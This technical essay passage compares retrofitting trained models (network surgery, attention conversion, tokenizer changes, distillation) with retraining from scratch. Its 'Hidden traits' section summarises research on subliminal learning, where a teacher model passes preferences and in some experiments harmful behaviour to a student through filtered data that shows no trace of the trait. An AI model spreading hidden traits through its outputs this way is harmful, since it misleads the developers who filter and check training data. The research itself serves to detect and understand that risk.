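Rerun needed less compute largely because the team had already learned from mistakes in the earlier run. While training OpenAI Five, the team ran many experiments with settings such as the learning rate and reversed some of them. Rerun changed only four settings, on a simple schedule based on what had worked. It also didn't have to learn an old version of the game and then adjust to a new one.

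The reason Rerun became stronger is less clear. The original network eventually stopped improving at a lower level of skill, which may be another case of the loss of plasticity seen in image networks, though the experiment didn't test for this. Surgery also left unused parts in the network, because removing them would usually have changed its behaviour. One leftover was a set of 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment. When a researcher set them all to zero, the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one, an improvement that months of training had not produced.

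Retraining from scratch caused one problem that OpenAI Five's longer training had avoided. When agents in the new run began to use the Divine Rapier item, they got worse, and they improved again only after the researchers banned them from buying it. Enemies can pick up this item when its owner dies, which makes the rewards from a game less predictable. OpenAI Five had encountered the item late in training, when each agent was already learning from the rewards of its whole team, and the researchers suspect that this prevented a similar decline.

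Rerun could not have been trained first, because its code and settings came from the ten months of work on OpenAI Five, and the final version of the game didn't exist when that work began. Some features also matter only in expert play, so the researchers needed an expert agent to test them on. Retraining for two months after each of twenty surgeries would have made the project take 40 months. If each retraining had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, four times as much as OpenAI Five used.

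Surgery was therefore the better method until the design settled, after which retraining was better. Using surgery during development and then retraining once, as OpenAI did, took a total of about 920 petaflop/s-days. In the break-even rule, Rerun's f was about 0.2. Rerun still overtook the old model, so everything the team had learned gave an efficiency multiplier m of at least 5. OpenAI Five had also stopped improving, so its weights were less useful as a starting point than the rule assumes.

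### Merging attention heads

In language models, developers most often replace attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The current token's query, compared with each stored key, determines how much of the matching value goes into the result:

output for token t = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q_t · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q_t · kⱼ / √d)

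Here d is the length of each list, and i and j run over all tokens up to t. The model keeps the old keys and values in memory, in the KV cache. It reads the whole cache for each new token, so long texts become slow and expensive to process.

A layer normally runs several of these calculations in parallel. Each is called a head and has its own queries, keys and values. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) reduced the cache by letting groups of heads share keys and values. They took the largest version of Google's T5, averaged the weights that produce the keys and values within each group, and trained the altered model for 5% of its original number of steps. With eight groups, the time per example fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28, and the average score on summarising, translation and question answering fell from 47.2 to 47.1.

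Averaging the old heads worked better than keeping just one, and both worked better than starting the shared heads from random weights. A conversion that keeps more of the information in the old weights leaves less to relearn. With eight groups, the model worked reasonably well before any further training, but a version that merged all the heads into one needed more training to be useful. That version was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, but its score fell to 46.6.

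Ainslie and colleagues did not train a large model with shared heads from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show whether conversion produced a worse model than retraining would have. They trained some smaller models with a single shared head from scratch, but these were so unstable that they failed when fine-tuned on long texts. Converted models were more stable, so starting from old weights can sometimes be an advantage in itself.

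### DeepSeek's sparse attention

A model can also save work by leaving most of the cache unread. DeepSeek added this ability to an existing model in 2025, as it describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The starting point was V3.1-Terminus, the last release of the version before. To each attention layer DeepSeek added an indexer, a small and cheap component that gives every earlier token s a score for its relevance to the current token t:

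score(t, s) = Σⱼ w_{t,j} × max(0, q_{t,j} · k_s)

Only the indexer uses these queries and keys, which are short lists of numbers, and the weights w determine how much each of its heads j counts. Ordinary attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens.

The conversion had two stages:

1. DeepSeek froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict where the existing attention layers were placing most weight.
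2. It switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens, so that the other weights could adapt.

DeepSeek-V3 originally trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the conversion added about 6% to that total. For the last token of a 128,000-token text, the main attention calculation now covers about a sixty-fourth as many tokens. The overall saving is smaller because the indexer still scores every token. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer Z.ai, estimates that the method reduces attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts.

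DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality. The old and new models had the same post-training and received nearly the same ratings from users who compared their answers. The new model scored four points higher on one independent test of reasoning over long documents. But it had trained on 6% more tokens, which could hide a small loss from the conversion.

Z.ai's use of the method gives cleaner evidence. The company had trained its GLM-5 base model on 28.5 trillion tokens. After a similar warm-up of the indexer, it adapted the model with 20 billion more, or about 0.07%. On four tests with texts of 128,000 tokens, the converted model scored higher than the original on two, the same on one, and 3.3 points lower on the other. When Z.ai fine-tuned both versions on the same examples, they did equally well.

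The method suits retrofitting because the existing attention weights still compute the same queries, keys and values, and the model only has to select among them. An indexer can leave out an important token, although *GLM-5* calls the method "lossless by construction". In a smaller Z.ai model with a trained indexer and no other adaptation, accuracy on the longest texts fell from 79.2% to 71.4%. Training on another 150 billion tokens brought it to within 0.4 points of the original.

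### Replacing attention with linear layers

Sparse attention still has to store a key and value for every token, because any of them might be needed later. Linear attention removes this growing store. It drops the exponential from the attention formula and applies a simple function φ to each query and key. The layer can then keep one running table S instead of the individual tokens:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t φ(k_t)ᵀ
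output for token t = S_t φ(q_t)

The table stays the same size however long the text is. With lists of 128 numbers, it has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, while an ordinary head's cache for 128,000 tokens has over 30 million. But all the tokens share this small space and interfere with one another, so the layer is less reliable at looking up an exact earlier word. Newer versions, such as Gated DeltaNet, reduce the problem by letting old contents fade and overwriting what the table held for a similar key.

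Since linear attention layers are poor at exact recall, most conversions keep some ordinary attention. In *Every Attention Matters*, Han, Tang and colleagues (2025) converted two mixture-of-experts models from Ant Group's Ling team, with 16 billion and 104 billion weights. They replaced four out of every five attention layers in the smaller model and seven out of eight in the larger one. The new layers inherited the weights that compute queries, keys and values, and some added parts began with random weights. Both originals had trained on 20 trillion tokens. Restoring their abilities took another 600 billion tokens for the smaller model and 1 trillion for the larger, or 3% and 5% of the original training. The usual training on longer texts followed.

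The converted models generated text more than twice as fast as the originals at 64,000 tokens and processed long inputs over 2.5 times as fast. On short texts they were no faster. They recovered over 98% of the original performance in most categories, with small losses in reasoning and specialist knowledge. After post-training, the larger model scored 86.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 87.0% for its counterpart with ordinary attention.

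Han and colleagues had also trained smaller models from scratch, in which the mixed design reached a lower loss than ordinary attention for the same compute. The converted models only roughly matched their originals, so the owner of an old model got the faster layers but little or none of the quality gain that a new model might have had.

Much shorter conversions are possible for small models. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, two open reasoning models, with Gated DeltaNet. They used about 3 billion tokens of further training, around 0.01% of what each model had originally seen. The work went as follows:

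1. They trained each new layer separately to produce the same output as the layer it replaced.
2. They trained the whole network to imitate the original model's predictions on existing texts, first short and then long.
3. They had the converted model write its own texts while the original model corrected its predictions, token by token.

The third step took two thirds of the tokens and mattered most. An error in a linear layer's table affects everything the model writes afterwards, and training on existing text never exposes the model to its own errors. In a test with 400 million tokens, training the converted Qwen model on its own text raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition to 33.3%, compared with 17.1% after the same amount of training on existing text.

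The finished models needed about a quarter as much memory as the originals for a 128,000-token text and handled about twice as many tokens per second when serving many users. They found hidden facts in texts of up to 32,000 tokens as well as the originals did. Their mathematical reasoning declined more, with Qwen keeping 83% of its original score and MiMo 93%. Most of the loss was on difficult problems. Qwen's score fell from 96.4% to 92.0% on an easier set, but from 73.8% to 52.5% on the 2024 competition. The competition scores were still improving near the end of the conversion, so longer training might recover more of the loss.

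Most earlier conversions did much worse on such tests. Raje and colleagues examined six, of which the best kept 68% of its original model's ability to find hidden facts and some kept almost none. The converted models' developers had mainly tested them on short questions, which barely require the abilities that linear layers weaken.

Z.ai's tests show how much the choice of layers matters. The company took a model with 9 billion weights, converted half of its attention layers in several ways, and trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. Some versions used linear layers, and others used a sliding window, which limits a layer to the most recent few thousand tokens. The table gives scores on 128,000-token texts.

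| Converted layers | General long-text test | Finding code in a large program |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| Sliding window in every second layer | 44.9 | 39.3 |
| Sliding window in layers chosen by a search | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 56.2 |
| A simplified Gated DeltaNet | 67.0 | 58.5 |

Choosing the layers by search avoided most of the damage on the general test. The simplified linear layer did better than the standard version, probably in part because it has no new parts and relies on the old query, key and value weights. Other researchers have looked for better ways to choose layers and initialize the new ones. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) converts every layer, then identifies which ones most need ordinary attention. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) trains a linear layer to imitate the old one and uses the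 result as the starting point for Mamba, a more elaborate recurrent layer.

Some ordinary attention will probably remain necessary. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that linear layers learn to recall information from the input far more slowly than attention does, and that even much longer training is unlikely to close the gap for long texts. In models that mix the two, their proportions and positions are fixed during pretraining. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) keeps these choices, which it describes as "baked into the released weights", and makes the remaining attention layers more efficient without any training.

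A design that works well in a new model can fail when it is added to a trained model with little further training. DeepSeek has long pretrained its models with a compressed form of the cache. When Raje and colleagues converted MiMo-7B to this form with about 3 billion tokens of recovery training, its score on the easier mathematics set fell from 97% to 27%. More training or a better conversion might have helped, but the linear version reached 93.8% with a similar amount of training.

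### Tokenizers, width and numerical format

Changing a tokenizer is harder, because the network looks up each token's row of weights by the token's number. Didenko (2026) points out in *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* that a new tokenizer reassigns nearly all the numbers. The old rows would then belong to the wrong pieces of text. Didenko therefore changed only part of the vocabulary. He replaced about 22% of the entries in tokenizers from Nvidia and OpenAI to make room for Ukrainian, which reduced the number of tokens in Ukrainian text by about a third and left English almost unchanged. The model would still have to learn weights for the new entries.

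*Bolmo* (2025) replaces the tokenizer of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, so that the model reads bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. The conversion first trains the new parts to reproduce the original model's behaviour, then trains the whole network. Both stages together used about 49 billion tokens, under 1% of the original's pretraining, and the converted model performs nearly as well as leading models with ordinary tokenizers. The new parts combine bytes into longer patches before passing them to the old layers, so those layers still receive units somewhat like the ones they were trained on.

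*One Byte, One Token* (2026) attempts a more extreme version, without patches, in a model with 27 billion weights. The vocabulary shrinks to 256 byte symbols, which the original tokenizer already contained, so there are no new rows to fill in. The difficulty is all in continued training, because the old layers have to learn to work with much smaller units. The model also needs several steps to read or write a typical word, so each text takes more compute to process.

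Width is difficult to change for a similar reason. A developer can widen the inside of one layer without disturbing the others. But all the layers of a transformer read from and add to a shared stream of numbers, so widening the stream changes the shape of nearly every weight matrix. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes hyper-connections, a partial way around this. The model carries several parallel copies of the stream, mixes them into one input of the usual size before each layer, and distributes the layer's output among the copies afterwards.

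In principle, a developer could add hyper-connections to a trained model without changing its output. Each copy of the stream would match the original if all the copies started out identical and each layer read their average and added its full output to every copy. DeepSeek's mixing rule makes this easier because it combines copies only in proportions that add up to 1, which leaves identical copies unchanged. As with the copied units in *Net2Net*, small differences in the mixing weights would then let the copies diverge, though the old model might not learn to make good use of them.

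DeepSeek used hyper-connections in a new model instead. Months after its successful retrofit of V3, it pretrained the larger version of V4 on 33 trillion tokens, with hyper-connections, two new forms of attention and the Muon optimizer. For a text of a million tokens, the new model needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, even though it uses more weights for each token. The retrofit took little compute and made an existing model faster, but DeepSeek still had reason to build a successor.

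Numerical format is the easiest of the three to change. A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values, so rounding a finished model's weights to four bits can reduce its accuracy. Developers can limit this loss by training the model further while it calculates with the rounded weights, so that training adjusts the weights to compensate for the rounding. Z.ai did this during fine-tuning for GLM-5, and DeepSeek did it during post-training for most of V4's weights. Neither company had to repeat pretraining. The smaller weights save memory immediately, but DeepSeek says current chips don't calculate any faster with its mixture of formats.

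Some parts of a network need more precise numbers than these. Han and colleagues found that the running tables in their linear layers needed 32-bit precision, because small rounding errors accumulated as the text got longer.

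## Distilling a trained model into a new one

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. This requires only the teacher's outputs, while growth, surgery and conversion all require finding a place for the old weights in the new network. The student and teacher can differ in size, layout and training method. A developer with a better design can use distillation to give a new network much of what an old one learned, or to train an old model on the outputs of a new one.

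### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary pretraining looks only at the probability that a model gives to the token that actually follows. Distillation compares the student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary with the teacher's, usually through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / s(w))

Here p(w) and s(w) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the word w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a text begins "She parked the" and the vocabulary has only three words.

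| Next word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| van | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| cat | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |

The divergence is 0.0851, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the average divergence over many texts. If the next word in the text were "car", ordinary training would make "car" more likely but would not teach the student that "van" is a better guess than "cat". The teacher's probabilities include that information. This may be why distillation works, but *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports several competing explanations and no consensus.

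This comparison requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in its simple form, a shared vocabulary. A developer who lacks either can fine-tune the student on text the teacher generated. With enough text, the goal is the same, because the words the teacher generates reflect its probabilities.

### The teacher's text or the student's own

A student trained on the teacher's text never encounters its own errors during training. Training on existing text had the same problem in the attention conversions by Raje and colleagues. A student may also copy the teacher's confident style without matching its accuracy.

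On-policy distillation uses the student's own text instead:

1. The student writes an answer to a problem.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. The training program makes tokens less likely where the student favoured them more than the teacher did, and more likely where it favoured them less.

The usual measure is the reverse divergence, D(student ‖ teacher), which swaps p and s in the formula. In the parking example it is 0.0920. The swap weights each word by the student's probability, so training concentrates on words the student is likely to produce.

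Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the methods to ways of learning chess. Training on the teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning is like playing alone and learning only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move. In one example, the student answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. Scoring the answer with the teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began this line of reasoning but hardly penalised the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

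Grading takes little compute because the teacher only has to process the answer once, and it can grade an unfinished answer. The company used about 77,000 prompts to raise an 8-billion-weight Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 60% to 70%. It estimates that reaching 70% by training on text the teacher wrote would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the compute for writing that text is counted. The estimate extrapolates from a run with 400,000 prompts.

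On-policy distillation can't teach a student model something that never appears in the student's own output, so developers usually begin by training it on the teacher's text. The teacher's grading of the student's output also helps less when the two models assign high probability to very different tokens. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures this difference by checking how many of the teacher's most likely next tokens are also among the student's.

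### What passes between old and new models

Distillation transfers learned behaviour in every case, but the algorithmic advance can be in a different place.

| Teacher and student | Where the advance is | What the student gets from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Old model to a better-designed successor | In the successor's design and training | What the old model learned |
| Strong new model to an older or smaller one | In the teacher | Some of the behaviour that the advance made possible |
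| Several specialists to one general model | Usually in the specialists' post-training or their shared base | The specialists' skills |

Only the successor has the new design, and it would have it even without a teacher. If a new model has faster attention layers, an older model trained to imitate it can learn to give similar answers, but it will still run at its old speed.

The distinction matters less for an optimizer, whose main product is a model that behaves better. If the overnight optimizer produced a stronger model and the older system learned to reproduce all of that model's behaviour, little of value would be missing. But the developer would still have to train the stronger model first, and the older network might not have the capacity to copy it.

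### Strong teachers and smaller students

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is a well-known example of how much a smaller model can gain from distillation. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It did not apply reinforcement learning to these models. For comparison, it applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows scores in percent for two versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

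| Test | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. The distilled model came fairly close with about a twentieth of the weights, although R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The largest Llama student scored 70.0%, so training on plain text could transfer the gains from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning to a network that another company had designed and pretrained.

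DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but they hardly improved and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A teacher's worked solutions can show a small model approaches that it would rarely or never find by trial and error. But the comparison leaves out R1's own post-training, and somebody had to train a strong model by another method before it could be distilled. DeepSeek thinks that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

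The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the computing required more directly. Alibaba took a model with 8 billion weights that had already been trained on text from teacher models and improved it in two ways, using only mathematics and programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | Not reported |
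| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the time. Alibaba also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 90.0% of AIME 2024 and 83.3% of AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged, while distillation raised them to 93.3% and 86.7%. These results fit the view that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already has. However, each competition has only 30 problems, so each increase amounts to one more problem solved.

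### The cost of a teacher

These savings assume that a good teacher already exists. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues measured what happens when it doesn't, using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. The total compute is approximately

3 × F_S × D_S + F_T × D_S + 3 × F_T × D_T

where F_S and F_T are the compute for one pass of a token through the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher to get its probabilities, and training the teacher. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running a model.

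Suppose the teacher is ten times as large as the student and trains on twice as many tokens. Training the student, running the teacher on the student's tokens, and training the teacher then take compute in the ratio 3 to 10 to 60. Distilling from an existing teacher therefore takes about four times as much compute as ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and training the teacher too raises this to about 24 times. A developer can get more use out of the extra compute by storing the teacher's probabilities, distilling several students, or selling access to the teacher.

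Busbridge and colleagues then asked which method gives the lower pretraining loss for a given amount of compute. Their fitted law favours ordinary training in two situations:

- The developer wants one student and would have to train a teacher for it.
- The student's budget of tokens or compute is large enough. The threshold rises with the student's size, and beyond it ordinary training matches or beats distillation even if the teacher costs nothing.

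Below the threshold, an existing teacher helps, but a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Past some point, the teacher's predictions become too hard for the student to imitate, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. According to the law, it comes from a difference in overall ability to learn, of which size is only one part. The best teacher for a small old model may therefore be weaker than the newest frontier system.

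Under the law, a student's loss approaches the teacher's as the student's size and training data grow without limit, so a successor that only imitated the old model would end up about as good as the old model. The old model is most useful early on, while the successor is still behind it. These experiments used much the same training method for both models. A successor with an efficiency multiplier of three would learn faster from ordinary text, so it would probably outgrow its teacher sooner than the law predicts.

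### Weaker teachers and old agents

A student model sometimes outperforms its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues saw students reach a lower loss than their teachers. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model of about GPT-2's ability. On language tasks, the resulting model typically performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. One plausible reason is that the strong model can already do the task, so the weak model's answers only have to indicate which task is intended, and some of the weak model's mistakes are too irregular to copy. GPT-4 still did much worse than it would have if fine-tuned on correct answers.

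Newer methods try to use only what the weaker model has gained. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses two versions of a model with 4 billion weights, from before and after reinforcement learning, and a frozen model with 8 billion. The difference between the two small versions indicates what reinforcement learning changed, and the larger model provides the baseline ability to which that change is added. A developer could use this method to test a post-training advance on a small model and then transfer the improvement to a larger one. Each training step takes 1,043 seconds, compared with 868 for ordinary on-policy distillation.

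A student model can outperform a larger teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion weights learned logic puzzles from a teacher with 8 billion weights that had been trained on them for 105 steps of reinforcement learning. With reverse distillation, the student scored above the teacher's 64.5%. With ordinary on-policy distillation, it improved, collapsed partway through, and then recovered without catching up. The puzzles are a narrow test, and the teacher may have had a good deal left to learn after 105 steps.

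Reinforcement learning in games offers better evidence on passing an old system's skills to a new design, because the game supplies a goal beyond imitation. In 2018 Simon Schmitt and colleagues at DeepMind used trained agents to "kickstart" new ones. They added an imitation term to the usual objective:

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × (difference from the old agent's choices)

The weight λ falls during training, so the new agent copies its teachers at first and later learns only from the game's rewards. On a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, a new agent with several specialist teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and finished with a score 42% higher. Unlike OpenAI's surgery, the method doesn't copy old weights into the new network, so researchers can change the network's design freely.

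Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google tested similar methods on ten Atari games in 2022. The teacher had trained on 400 million frames, and each student had only 10 million. Without the teacher's help, a student reached about 40% of the teacher's level. With QDagger, the best method, students surpassed the teacher in three quarters of the games. QDagger builds on DAgger, an older procedure in which an expert corrects a learner in situations the learner has reached. Thinking Machines Lab also cites DAgger as an inspiration for its work on language models.

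Unlike pure distillation, kickstarting spares the new agent the slow early stage of learning and removes the teacher before imitating it limits the agent's progress. A language-model developer can do something similar by following distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek didn't do this with the models it distilled from R1, but expected that it would improve them substantially. In pretraining, the equivalent would be to train the new model first on an old model's probabilities and then on ordinary text. It is unclear how much compute this would save for a frontier model with a new design.

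### Several specialists into one model

In 2026 several developers used on-policy distillation to combine models that they had trained separately. DeepSeek produced specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained one general model to match them, as *DeepSeek-V4* describes, by minimising

Σ wᵢ × D(student ‖ specialist i)

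where wᵢ is the importance of each specialist. More than ten teachers took part, with the mathematics specialist grading mathematics and so on. For the previous model, DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks at this stage. It says that distillation largely avoids the loss of ability that often results from such mixtures.

V4's new attention layers and Muon training came from the new pretraining run, and distillation only combined what the specialists learned afterwards. But separate specialists make post-training advances easier to adopt. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one expert in reasoning and agent tasks and another in helpfulness, safety and conversation. Its developers could train and test each expert independently before combining them. A developer with a better method for mathematics could retrain only the mathematics specialist and then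 combine the specialists again.

Developers differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, because using only the token the student chose gives noisier gradients and often makes training unstable. To save memory, it stores the output of each teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities when needed. *Motif 3* (2026) combines seven specialists using only the chosen tokens, and scores the student's answers solely by the probability the teacher assigns to them, regardless of whether they are right.

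On-policy distillation may not always be necessary here. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on fixed text worked as well, and merging the specialists' weights directly recovered most of the gains. The paper's own merger of specialists that handle both images and text closed 67% of the gap between the base model and its teachers before any distillation. Another team's uniform merger of text specialists closed less than half. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has each specialist answer problems in its field, records the inputs to every layer, and finds the merged weights by solving one set of linear equations per layer. Merging relies on the specialists sharing a base model, so that a weight in one still has much the same role in another. It wouldn't work between an old model and a successor with a different network.

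### Hidden traits

A shared base model also lets a student pick up traits that its training text doesn't appear to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. In one experiment, a teacher with a preference for owls wrote only sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had removed every reference to the trait. Computer code and mathematical reasoning could also carry traits, and the traits included broadly harmful behaviour. In the original experiments, this happened only when the teacher and student had the same base model or ones that behaved alike.

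The likely explanation is that the same weights affect both the numbers a model writes and its opinions about animals. The change that makes the teacher like owls also slightly alters its numbers. A student with the same starting weights can match those numbers by making a similar change, which also gives it the preference. A student with different starting weights would probably match them in some other way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this with tests of ten traits. Adding a trait's direction to a model's internal signals improved its predictions of text most reliably when the same model had written that text.

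Useful skills can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model that had learned to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and another copy of the original model trained on those answers. In one set-up, the copy's accuracy at counting letters rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

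Other experiments have found some transfer between dissimilar models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences could pass between small models with different starting weights, training texts and sizes. A common starting point evidently makes the effect much stronger in many cases but isn't necessary.

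The role of the training method is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This is hard to check for the GPT models in the original experiments because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the effect does extend to full training, specialist models and updated versions of an old model are the students most likely to inherit its hidden faults, even from carefully filtered text. A successor trained from new random weights would be less likely to inherit them.

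## What retraining from scratch costs and how long it takes

A successor trained from random weights can use a better method from its first step, but its developer has to pay for all of its training. Two simple formulas give a fair estimate of the compute and time for the main training run. The experiments before that run usually cost more than the run itself, and post-training and testing add time afterwards.

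### The arithmetic of a training run

For a transformer, pretraining takes approximately

C = 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of active weights and D is the number of tokens. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and computing the gradients adds about four more operations per weight. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers, which matters more for long texts. The time is

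time = C / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to check both formulas. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

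C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 35% of the H800's peak of 9.89 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is higher, so utilization measured against that peak would be lower.

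*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) gives the same details for a much smaller model, which one person trained on rented chips.

| | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Vergnes's model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 37 billion | 3.848 billion |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 65.3 billion |
| Compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 8 B200s |
| Time | 54 days | 43 hours |
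| Operations per second per chip | 3.4 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| Price | $5.3 million | $998 |
| Operations per dollar | 6.2 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 |

The newer chips did about 3.6 times as much work per second and 2.4 times as much per dollar. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek's price is based on an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour and eight chips in one machine lose little time to communication.

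A run of 10^26 operations would be about 30 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's. At DeepSeek's speed per chip, it would take 2,048 chips four and a half years, or 100,000 chips about 34 days. It would cost roughly $160 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $66 million at Vergnes's rate. The largest developers have enough chips for this. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of somewhat under 4 million H100s, which have about the same peak speed as H800s.

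### Experiments, post-training and testing

DeepSeek put the cost of V3's full training at $5.576 million, including an extension to longer texts and a brief post-training. That figure excludes earlier research and the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, which can cost far more than the training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training their released models, including post-training.

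| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. If DeepSeek had divided its spending as Z.ai did, the whole programme behind V3 would have cost about $45 million. The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of most of the runs. Leaving out MiniMax's video models, for example, lowers its share to about 12%. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

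Only part of this cost should be attributed to retraining. Developers run many of the experiments to find better methods, and they would have to pay for those even if an existing model could adopt the results directly. Once someone has found a better optimizer, the extra cost of a successor is the final run plus any tests needed before committing to it. Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to save on experiments by copying what works, which fits MiniMax's share but not Z.ai's.

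Tests at increasing scale are hard to skip, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes such experiments as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a big run. Training with a new recipe can also be unstable. When Magic first tried to scale up its pretraining in late 2024, the runs "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", and the company had to fix bugs, numerical precision and its rules for choosing settings before it could continue. DeepSeek trained V3 without such instability and never had to return to an earlier copy of the weights, but it used an architecture it had already tested in V2.

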